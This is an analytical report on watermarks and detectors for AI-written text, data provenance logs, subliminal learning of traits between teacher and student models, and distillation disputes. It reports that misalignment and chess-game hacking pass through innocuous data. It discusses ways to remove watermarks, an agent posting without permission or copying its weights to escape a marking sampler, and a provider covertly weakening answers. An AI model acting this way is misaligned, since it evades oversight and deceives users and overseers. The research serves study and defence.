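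Attackers can also exploit filtering. Kerner and colleagues consider an attacker who tries to trick a company into training on generated images or discarding natural ones. With text, someone who had learned to imitate a provider's watermark could add it to human writing, and the provider's filter would then discard that writing.

### Detectors that need no watermark

Other detectors look for the typical wording and structure of AI text. They need no key, so one detector can cover many providers as well as open-weight models.

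*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, found 97% of the fully AI-generated documents. So did Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that was simply asked who had written each text. Of 9,687 English documents known to be written by humans, Pangram flagged none as AI-generated and Gemini flagged one.

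At those rates, the generated share in the second row of the table would fall from 40% to about 2%, compared with 32% using the watermark. This comparison favours the detectors because their test documents averaged 751 words, more than twice the length of those in the example. Also, when a model had written or polished a person's ideas, the best detectors identified the prose as AI-written only about 80% of the time. However, the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of just 2% of the words, and Pangram is designed not to count edits that small.

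A detector of this kind can fail on text from a new model. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts, then trained detectors on the results. Detectors trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4, but only 3.8% of those by its successor, Muse-Glimmer. The biggest failures came where a new model's vocabulary differed most from that of earlier models.

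Training detectors on every model did not fully solve the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors side by side, they caught nearly every rewrite but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram 3.3.2 flagged one human abstract in 5,000 and missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of rewrites, depending on the model. These results are much worse than Desai and colleagues', probably in part because a rewritten abstract keeps a person's content and the Pangram version was older.

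A watermark detector doesn't depend on a model's style, so it needs no retraining when the provider releases a new model with the same scheme and key. It is also much cheaper to run on a whole crawl than a model that judges each page. Desai and colleagues put the list price of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. A Common Crawl snapshot contains about 1.6 billion usable pages on average, so checking a whole snapshot would cost roughly $43 million with Sol and $600 million with Pangram. A company running its own model would pay less than the list price, but would still have to run the model on every page.

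In *DeGenTWeb*, He, Ardi and colleagues (2026) used Binoculars, a free detector, to check fifteen pages from each of 100,000 websites for about $300. At that price, a full snapshot would cost about $320,000. But Binoculars missed all 67 sites they made with Wix's new AI website builder in September 2026, and every test site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. In a smaller test, another detector, Pangram, correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half of them from Wix sites.

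He and colleagues also found that judging whole sites works much better than judging single pages. On sites made with older models, Binoculars recognised only 87% of the generated pages. When they combined the scores of fifteen pages from each site, they missed at most 1.5% of the generated sites and wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of the human ones in nine trials out of ten.

The same approach could help with watermarks. If one provider's model wrote all fifteen pages with the same key, combining their scores would make the signal about 3.9 (√15) times as clear. Combining scores would not help on a forum where each post has a different author.

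### Internal logs and other records

A laboratory can recognise the text it generates for training without a watermark. When it makes synthetic data on route 2 or collects scored attempts on route 3, its software can store the model's name, the date and the prompt with each text. These records work for code and single-word answers as well as long prose, and they don't produce statistical false positives. They also contain details that a watermark leaves out, such as whether the answer passed its test.

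Laboratories can keep similar records of research work. For code, records of who or what submitted each change are a far better source than watermarks, which are hard to detect there. Anthropic could hardly have used a watermark to estimate that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code.

Logs fail when text leaves the system that recorded it. If an employee copies a model's explanation into a shared document, the label may not be copied with it. Logs also don't cover text from another company's model.

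A provider could in principle find its own public output in a crawl by comparing the pages with stored replies. Nemecek and colleagues cite work by Krishna and colleagues that recommends this kind of search as a defence against paraphrasing. The provider would have to keep and search an enormous archive of its replies to users, which it may not be able to do if it has promised to delete conversations. A watermark lets the provider recognise its text without keeping a copy, which is the clearest advantage of watermarks over logs.

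A web page's date and address also help indicate whether AI wrote its text. A copy archived before 2022 is very unlikely to contain text from a modern language model. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI had written or edited text on 29.5% of .com pages in August 2026, but on only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. A developer could give more weight to old copies and to .edu and .gov pages without running a detector, though this would favour official and academic writing and leave out recent events.

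### Origin as a stand-in for quality

Critics of this filtering can object that whether a person or a model wrote a document is a poor guide to its quality. Filtering by origin keeps badly written human pages and discards correct proofs, tested programs and clear explanations written by models. Since checked synthetic data can improve the next model, removing all of it could make that model worse.

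An experiment by Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, supports this objection. They trained a detector that needs no watermark and used its scores to decide how often each document should appear in the training data. If q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a model wrote a document, the document's weight is proportional to

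(1 − q)ᵇ,

where b controls how strongly the method favours human text. With b = 1, a document with q = 0.1 is nine times as likely to be drawn as one with q = 0.9. With b = 2, it is 81 times as likely.

On text like its training data, the detector scored the generated document higher than the human one in 98.6% of random pairs. This fell to 94.3% on new subjects and text from an unfamiliar model. Drayson and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, over several generations on mixtures of Wikipedia text and the models' own output. The models got worse without weighting, but weighting prevented collapse and lowered the last generation's perplexity by between 1.5% and 26%.

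When half of the data was human-written, weighting even beat a perfect filter that removed every generated document. This suggests that some of the generated text was useful, but the weighted models may have benefited from more training. The weighted method drew one and a half times as many examples as the collection contained, while the perfect filter left only half the collection. The experiment used models with at most 360 million parameters and did not pretrain any from scratch, so it provides little evidence of how much a frontier developer would gain.

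If developers filter only for quality and ignore origin, current filters can favour poisoned text over ordinary web text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested quality filters on text from Poison Fountain, which opponents of AI use to contaminate training data. A classifier meant to find educational pages rated this text above ordinary web text from FineWeb, a widely used public training set. The filtering process for C4, another public dataset, kept 50.8% of the poisoned text but only 15.3% of an ordinary crawl, partly because most of the crawl was not in English. A stricter process, DCLM, kept only 0.1% of the poisoned text, but also only 0.2% of the ordinary crawl. A label showing where text came from could therefore give developers information that a quality score misses, though a watermark would help only if the model that wrote the text had applied one.

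Giving flagged documents less weight would reduce the harm from mistakes. In the first row of the table, a developer could give them a quarter of the normal weight. The marked share would then fall from 20% to 12.5%, compared with 9.6% if the developer dropped them. The 8,000 wrongly flagged human documents and the good answers among the marked ones would still contribute to training.

The right weight depends on how useful the flagged documents are, which a watermark doesn't measure. A developer could choose the weight by training small models with different weights and comparing the results. The developer could also use the flags to decide where to run expensive checks, for example by running the code in flagged programming answers and keeping the answers that work. Weighting is a poor compromise for someone who shares the concern in the Alignment Forum reply, because even correct and useful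 AI text would still teach the model to predict other AIs.

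## Tracing a model's ancestry through its training data

For safety reasons, a developer may need to know which model wrote a text, even if the text is accurate and useful. A model can pass on a preference or a harmful disposition to another model trained on its text, even when the text is unrelated to that trait, so a reader would find nothing wrong with it. If a company discovers that one of its models has a dangerous fault, it needs to know which later models were trained on that model's output.

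### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The basic experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it in its system prompt (its standing instructions) that it loves owls.
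2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
3. They discard any reply that refers to the trait or contains anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal and compare its answers with those of a control student, which trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction.

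Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the controls. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

A harmful disposition passed on the same way. Students trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher gave dangerous answers more often, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* quotes Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who suspects that the filters missed some meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance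 at matching them to traits.

A replication supports Cloud's reply. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a simple classifier to separate a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones. The classifier scored the biased teacher's list higher in 53% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A person checking the data would have little chance of spotting the problem.

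### Why close relatives pass on traits

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the result. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that gives how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

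ηJᵀJΔ,

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. It moves the student closer whenever the two models' outputs differ on those prompts, whatever the prompts are about. Cloud compares a network to pushpins joined by strings, where pulling one string towards its position in the teacher's network pulls the others along.

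The theorem requires a shared starting point, because unrelated models have different matrices J and their weights do not correspond. It also covers only the first step of training, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that the overlap stayed weakly positive throughout training in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, but the same may not hold in a language model.

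Experiments with unrelated models mostly agree with the theorem. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a preference for cats would pass between Qwen and OLMo, an open American model. The Qwen student named cats in 2.0% of its answers before training and 1.2% after. The OLMo student went from 1.5% to 1.7%.

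A larger study did find some transfer between unrelated models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on number lists and counted how many gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table gives the share of students that did so and, for those students only, the median rise in the animal's probability.

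| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared origin is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much larger. Most of the Pythia models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different ones often came after training long enough to damage the student's general command of language.

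### How reliable the effect is

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the original result in Qwen and Google's Gemma but found almost no effect in Mistral's Ministral. The effect also depended on the trait. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

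Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. LoRA is a common method that adds a small set of weights to a model and trains only those. When they trained all the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also weakened sharply when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the training prompt but 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

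Lawrence Feng disputed the first of these findings in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026). Using the same Qwen model, Feng adjusted the learning rate for each setting and increased the number of examples from 10,000 to as many as a million. With enough different examples, students acquired the trait even when training updated all their weights. The conditions in a laboratory that trains a successor on a huge amount of its own model's output are closer to Feng's than to those of Nief and colleagues.

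The trait can be more complex than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student trained on number lists containing no names or French, but answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another test, the teacher cheated at a chess game it could win only by hacking the software. After training on the teacher's numbers, students tried to hack the game in 58.3% of attempts, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

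In both tests, the teacher and student shared a base model, and the student received the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step. A company has these probabilities for its own models, but a customer who buys only text does not, so hidden traits are a bigger concern when a company trains a model on the output of a closely related one than when a rival copies one of the company's models.

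### What a watermark would reveal

If the teacher had watermarked its number lists, a detector could show which provider they came from and, if the provider used a separate key for each model, which model wrote them. A developer could use this to check text that it collects from the web or buys. If it finds its own watermark there, a model related to its next one probably wrote the text, and traits pass most easily between related models.

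But the detector could not separate the owl lists from the control lists. GPT-4.1 wrote both, and only the system prompt differed. Both would carry the same mark, because the key identifies only the model that wrote the text.

A trait can also survive in training data after the watermark is destroyed. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. The new lists passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the originals in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% as much in OLMo. The original lists had no watermark, but redrawing the numbers would have destroyed nearly all of one, because the mark depends on which number follows which.

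Some traits reach a student without any text from the teacher, through probabilities or scores that a text watermark cannot mark. In a second experiment by Tang and colleagues, the students wrote all the training text and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) reduced the teacher's part to a single score for each answer. A judge that preferred one animal scored a student's lists of invented syllables or numbers, and the student's own preference shifted towards that animal in 17 of 48 test settings. The shifts were small, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from another model family. But *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a preference passed on through a judge's choices sometimes grew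 stronger in a second round of training.

When the teacher does write text, detection depends on how freely it could choose its words or numbers. Random number lists are a good place for a watermark. If each digit is one token and all ten digits are equally likely, a marked digit adds about 2.9 on average to the score in Aaronson's scheme, and an unmarked digit adds 1. The thirty digits in ten three-digit numbers would then score about 88 if marked, compared with about 30 if unmarked, where the unmarked score has a standard deviation of 5.5.

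Most numbers in training data are not random, though, and exact values leave as little room for a watermark as code does. Fernandez and colleagues had a model rewrite existing documents to add watermarks. This worked well on books but poorly on programs, because a rewritten program still has to run.

It is better to look for a hidden trait directly. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, do this with a method called SALVE, based on the idea that a biased teacher's system prompt should predict the data the teacher generates better than any other prompt. SALVE first adjusts a set of numbers that stands in for the prompt until the model predicts the data as well as possible. The model then puts those numbers into words, one sentence at a time, and SALVE keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

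In 18 of 20 runs, SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal, and it sometimes worked on data that had not changed a student model. It was less reliable when the researchers biased the teacher by altering its internal activations instead of its prompt. The main tests covered simple preferences in small models, so it is unclear whether SALVE could find a subtle harmful disposition in a frontier model's data.

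### Dataset records and signed logs

A company can use its internal logs to trace the data it generates itself. Each dataset's record should include the exact version of the model, the teacher's system prompt, the filters, and every later training run that used the data. With such a record, the company could immediately tell the owl lists from the control lists. The record could also cover the scores and probabilities that a watermark cannot mark.

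Suppose model A generates training data for model B, which then generates training data for model C. If the company finds a dangerous fault in A a year later, it can use its records to identify B and then C, and test both. A detector run on C's training data would find B's watermark and at most a faint trace of A's.

The records should also cover what the teacher trained on. Tang and colleagues compared teachers that had learned the same preference from differently written documents. Some teachers passed on much more of the preference than others, although their own preferences were about equally strong. Testing a teacher's behaviour is therefore not enough to predict what its students will learn.

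An ordinary record is easy to change. In a signed log, the company uses a hash function to compute a fingerprint of each dataset and its record, then signs the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the entry since. If every entry also includes the previous entry's fingerprint, an auditor who kept an earlier fingerprint can tell whether the company later deleted or rewrote anything.

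A signature does not prove that an entry is true. A company could sign a false record or leave out a dataset, so auditors would have to compare the log with the actual training runs. A log also cannot list a trait that nobody has noticed, but once somebody finds one, the log shows which models to check.

No company's log covers what a rival does with text it has collected, so a watermark may be the only evidence of origin there.

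### Distillation by rival companies

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

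The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object that the companies broke the providers' terms of use and hid their identities, for example by sending requests through resellers and sharing subscriptions among teams of developers. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists allegations that Moonshot AI took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models, and that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies also argue that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it obtained this way.

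China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day. A spokesperson called them groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on these grounds. The dispute has continued in Washington. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

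The published evidence concerns accounts and traffic, and no public accusation appears to have rested on a watermark. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. Such records can show who collected the text and how, but not what they did with it.

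The timing also explains why nobody has used a watermark to trace the alleged copying. Most of it took place before Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their watermarks, so most of the copied text was probably unmarked. No test could find a watermark in a model trained on unmarked text.

Claude's API now marks text by default, so Anthropic could check for later copying with the radioactivity test, which looks for traces of a key in a model's predictions. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, which allows the most sensitive form of the test. Anthropic could also run the test on the exact answers it sent to suspicious accounts. Sander and colleagues designed TextSeal partly to detect unauthorised distillation of this kind.

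A positive result would be strong evidence that a model had trained on Claude's text, but not that its developer had broken rules. The developer might have collected the text from public web pages or from a dataset someone else had published. A strong trace would make an accidental source less likely, since marked text is probably a small share of a web crawl. Anthropic could also combine the result with its account records. Other people would have to trust Anthropic's calculation unless a neutral examiner repeated it with the key. A negative result would not rule out that the developer had used Claude's text, because deliberate cleaning can weaken the trace or hide it from some tests.

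A rival that copies a model could pick up its hidden traits as well as its skills. This should be less likely for the Chinese companies, whose base models are unrelated to Claude and GPT. But Hu and colleagues cite research in which traits passed between unrelated models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects, as millions of varied exchanges would.

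## Arguments for and against marking as a safety measure

Marking may have safety benefits besides tracing copied text, but some arguments about them conflict. For example, if watermarks spoiled training data, they might slow AI development, or they might make the next models less safe.

### Slowing the loop by spoiling training data

One argument counts damage to training data as a benefit. It is a reconstruction, not a position taken from a named author:

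1. Successors learn partly from earlier models' output.
2. A watermark makes that output worse training data.
3. Worse training data slows the development of more capable models.
4. Slower development gives people more time to make the models safe.

Therefore, marking makes recursive self-improvement safer.

The second premise has little support, since student models trained on marked mathematics solutions did about as well as those trained on unmarked ones. Even if it were true, a leading laboratory could avoid most of the effect because it runs its own sampler and can switch the watermark off for text it trains on while leaving it on for the public. A small company that trains on web pages or on answers bought through Claude's API can't switch the watermark off.

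Suppose a leader and a follower each gain ten points of capability a year, and four of the follower's ten come from using the leader's public output. If a watermark makes that output a quarter less useful, the follower gains nine points a year and the leader still gains ten. The widening gap might help if the leader is the more careful of the two, but the watermark doesn't slow the leader's own self-improvement loop.

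A provider could strengthen the watermark until it harmed models trained on the copied text, but paying customers would get the same damaged answers. A fixed key can target copiers with less effect on customers, because only a model trained on many answers is repeatedly exposed to the key's word preferences. In experiments so far, though, these preferences have been too weak to do much harm to models trained on watermarked text.

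### Passing faults on to successors

The opposite argument, also a reconstruction, treats the same damage as a danger:

1. A watermark changes some of what a model writes, including some refusals and tool calls.
2. A successor that trains on this text may copy the changes.
3. Nobody knows how those changes affect a frontier model.

Therefore, marking could make successors less reliable or less aligned.

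Erz (2026), a text-analysis scholar, comes close to this view in *On AI Text Watermarking*. Erz uses generative AI in research and worries that conclusions could suffer if a model picks some tokens more often for reasons unrelated to its training data. Erz adds that nobody can know how watermarking will affect later uses of the text, but thinks both sides of the debate have valid points.

The reliability argument is weak wherever a verifier checks the work. The tests that catch other bugs also catch bugs caused by the watermark. Even in the coding experiment on Llama, the watermark added far fewer mistakes than the model made on its own.

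The argument is harder to dismiss for alignment. Under a fixed key, a watermark affects output systematically within each context. Across all contexts, the effect is real but not systematic, and Mowshowitz fairly compares it to a butterfly's effect on the weather. The start of a reply is the context that matters most, because one key can push the first word of every answer towards compliance or refusal. A model trained on these replies would learn this preference more easily than most, because every example repeats it. Fine-tuning on a million marked replies could therefore change how often a successor refuses, in a direction nobody chose.

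No published experiment appears to have tested this. If it happens, a provider could either leave the first few words of each reply unmarked or turn the watermark off for text it uses in safety training, and still mark nearly all of its public text.

### A cheap public good

Mowshowitz and Aaronson both defend marking, and their case runs roughly as follows:

1. A non-distortionary watermark does not make answers worse.
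2. It costs the provider almost nothing to run.
3. It helps people find out whether a model wrote a text.

Therefore, providers should mark their text.

Mowshowitz calls watermarking "pro-social" and says its marginal cost is very close to zero. Aaronson sees no inherent trade-off between watermarking and quality, and thinks the main obstacle is a collective-action problem. OpenAI feared that customers would leave for a competitor that didn't watermark its output, so a law that applied to every provider would remove that reason not to watermark. Aaronson had hoped that California would pass such a law, and now thanks the EU for passing one.

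The third premise depends on who can use the detector, because a mark that only its provider can read is useful mainly to the provider. Mowshowitz says Google has had a public detector for over two years, but Aaronson says Google restricted access so heavily that academics got little use from it. Anthropic's detector is still in private preview.

Mowshowitz's main concern is that the worst users will remove the watermark, run the detector to confirm it is gone, and then cite the clean result in their defence. Mowshowitz expects this to be rare, because anyone can already rewrite AI text until Pangram classifies it as human, yet almost nobody does, and because removing a watermark on purpose is a sign of guilt. Edwards similarly expects copyright lawyers and consumer authorities to treat the use of a removal tool as "quite a smoking gun". These arguments are less reassuring about AI companies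 than about students, because a company that wants to train on a million marked answers has engineers who can automate the removal, and they only have to build the tool once.

Mowshowitz quotes a critic who thinks the only reasonable ground for anger about watermarks is that they stop models from writing anonymously. This is an advantage for safety. The sampler adds the watermark outside the model, so if an agent posts online without permission, its posts carry the mark whatever the agent is trying to do. The protection is limited, because the agent could have an unmarked model paraphrase its posts, or could copy its own weights to another computer and run them with a sampler that adds no watermark.

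### False assurance

Critics can accept that watermarks are cheap and still doubt that anyone should rely on them:

1. Providers ask the public to trust their marks and their promises about them.
2. Outsiders cannot check most of these promises on the products people actually use.
3. A safeguard that outsiders cannot check may fail without their noticing.

Therefore, marking can give false assurance.

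Nemecek and colleagues make most of this argument, although they do not oppose watermarking. They blame the public anger of August 2026 on the lack of a way to check Anthropic's claims, and warn that marking could become a "compliance ritual". They think much of the confusion comes from treating tests of a published method, such as SynthID-Text on an open model, as if they settled questions about Claude or Gemini.

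The disputed claims fall into three classes. Anyone can test the first with public tools. Testing the second requires the provider's cooperation, and testing the third requires institutions that do not yet exist, such as independent auditors. The table applies these classes to the deployed products.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What outsiders need |
|---|---|---|
| The mark lowers quality (users), or has no practical effect on it (Google and Anthropic) | Matched outputs with the mark on and off | The provider's cooperation |
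| Readers cannot notice the mark (Google and Anthropic) | Blind comparisons by people | The provider's cooperation |
| The mark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens (Anthropic) | Inspection of the text and the token counts | Public tools |
| The mark secretly identifies users (users), or cannot (Anthropic) | An audit of how the company assigns keys | New institutions |
| The mark is easy to remove, or impossible to remove (users), or survives light editing (Anthropic) | Standard editing tests on the real detector | The provider's cooperation |
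| Human writing that Claude edited also carries the mark (Anthropic) | Tests of the detector on such text | The provider's cooperation |
| Even a low error rate wrongly flags many texts at scale (OpenAI, 2024) | Published settings and error rates | The provider's cooperation and new institutions |
| Detection is harder on some groups, such as non-native speakers (OpenAI, 2024) | Results for each language and user group | The provider's cooperation |

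The argument about identifying users is the hardest to settle. The published SynthID-Text method puts no information about the user into the text, but a company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text to its source by checking which key matches. No outside test could show whether a company was doing this or using one key for all customers.

Separate keys would also make distillation easier to trace. Brian Slesinsky, commenting on Aaronson's post, asked whether Anthropic could use its keys to find accounts that resell access to China. If it could, watermark traces in a rival's model might identify the accounts that supplied the text. But this would break Anthropic's promise that nobody can trace the watermark to a person or organisation, and it would reduce ordinary users' privacy.

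Nemecek and colleagues propose five requirements:

1. Providers release matched outputs with and without the mark, and a detector that reports its score as well as a verdict.
2. Providers disclose the watermark's configuration, including whether it switches off when the model has little choice of token and how much of each kind of output this affects.
3. Accredited auditors examine how companies manage their keys. Providers also publish their detectors' error rates, and people can dispute a result without relying only on the provider.
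4. Everyone evaluates watermarks under one protocol, with separate results for each language and type of content.
5. All providers' detectors accept text and return scores through a common interface.

A single company could meet the first two at little expense, because producing matched outputs only requires changing a setting. The other three need an auditor, an agreed protocol and a coordinating body. Nemecek and colleagues note that the AI Act lets the European Commission impose binding common rules if the voluntary Code proves inadequate.

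The argument shows only that providers' promises are unproven. The promise about hidden characters, the only one in the table that anyone can test on the real product, has held up. Outsiders can also learn something about the other promises, as Desyatirikov did by comparing Claude models before and after they gained the watermark. A laboratory can test whether Claude's marked code is good enough for its work without knowing how good the unmarked code would be.

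None of the five requirements would make a company disclose whether it marks the text it trains its own models on, or whether it reuses a key from one model to the next, and both matter for recursive self-improvement. The audits could cover key reuse, since Nemecek and colleagues want auditors to examine how companies rotate their keys. Disclosing whether training text is marked would need a separate requirement.

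### Incumbents and open models

Some critics accept that a watermark works but object to whom it helps. Danylo Yakymenko, another commenter on Aaronson's blog, fears "regulatory, economic, and monopolistic capture" by large American AI companies but does not explain how it would happen. A reconstruction can fill the gap:

1. Large providers hold the keys and detectors for most marked text.
2. They can therefore find their own output in a web crawl, trace copying by rivals and choose who else may check a text.
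3. Smaller developers cannot do these things with other companies' marks.

Therefore, marking strengthens the companies that already lead.

Large providers' advantage over small companies comes from controlling detection. Adding a watermark is a lesser burden, because Google's implementation is open source and a company that builds on another's model can rely on that model's watermark. A common detection interface, or a watermark that anyone can check with a public key, would remove much of the advantage, although large providers would still gain from tracing unauthorised copies.

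A separate argument, which Edwards and Erz support in part, concerns users who leave:

1. Some people object to watermarks or want to hide their use of AI.
2. They can run an open-weight model without one.
3. Open-weight models also lack the monitoring that a provider applies to its own service.

Therefore, marking may push some use of AI towards less supervised models.

Some evidence supports the first premise. Mowshowitz quotes Eleanor Berger, who isn't worried about quality but objects to any change in output that doesn't serve the customer. She feels more drawn to open models each time it happens. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of users cancelling Claude subscriptions. They add that a removal tool gathered more than ten thousand stars within a week on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without published evidence that it worked. Neither the cancellations nor the stars show how many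 people moved to an open model.

Mowshowitz replied that moving to ChatGPT would not help, because OpenAI would mark its text too. This was only partly right, since OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text in the EU but not elsewhere, and lets API customers choose whether to mark theirs. Most users will probably care more about price and ability than about a mark they cannot see. People who buy training data have a stronger reason to switch, because a watermark could later show where their model's training text came from. Marking may therefore drive away the buyers it would be most useful to trace.

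### Anthropic's limits on help with AI development

Two months before its watermark, Anthropic tried a measure aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model that it also offers to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. The original system card, which documents the model's safety, described limits on requests for help with building frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines, software for training across many computers, and AI chip design.

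According to the passage that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced, Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) explains that the company worries about speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks but who may not have matching safeguards. The company admits it is uncertain how severe the risk is.

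Critics objected most to the secrecy. Jonathon Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, explained the problem in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). After a bad answer, a developer could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution or a hidden limit had applied. Suppose the model fails on 20% of ordinary requests and on 50% of those it deliberately weakens, and a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the limits cover a particular request. After one failure, that chance rises only to

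(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 22%.

The developer would have to repeat similar requests many times to be confident either way.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the policy analyst Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage". The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert found the hidden restriction appalling but accepted, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic's right to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* similarly defends the limits on frontier development but calls the secrecy a serious mistake.

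Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the limits visible, but it kept them, although Willison would have preferred it to drop them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* shows that in September 2026 the limits still applied to a narrow set of tasks on Fable 5 and 5.1. In Claude's apps, an older Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Through the API, the request stops with a stated reason unless the developer has set up a replacement model. For the newest public model, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but it is unclear whether the limits on AI development also apply.

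#### How a weakened answer differs from a watermark

Many users feared in August that the watermark secretly made Claude's answers worse. The June limits were designed to do that to certain answers. Anthropic planned to apply them by altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or using a small set of extra trained weights. All three methods change the probabilities the sampler draws from, whereas a non-distortionary watermark replaces only the random numbers used to draw.

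Someone with the key can later detect a watermark in a long enough text, but a weakened answer looks like an ordinary mistake. This difference matters for safety as well as for customer trust. One risk the system card assesses is that a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI developers. If a provider secretly weakens some answers, its customers cannot tell this policy from sabotage by the model itself.

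The June episode also helps explain the distrust in August. Users had recently learned that Anthropic was willing to weaken answers without telling them, which gave them a reason to doubt an assurance about quality that they could not check. Mowshowitz, by contrast, attributes the anger over watermarks mainly to an irrational dislike of the company.

#### Who the limits slow down

The limits apply to Anthropic's customers but not to its own researchers. In a video for investors that Willison transcribed, the company's co-founder Tom Brown says that Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. Similar work on a new type of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months. Some of this work is writing kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip, and the limits on Fable cover kernels for certain unusual chips.

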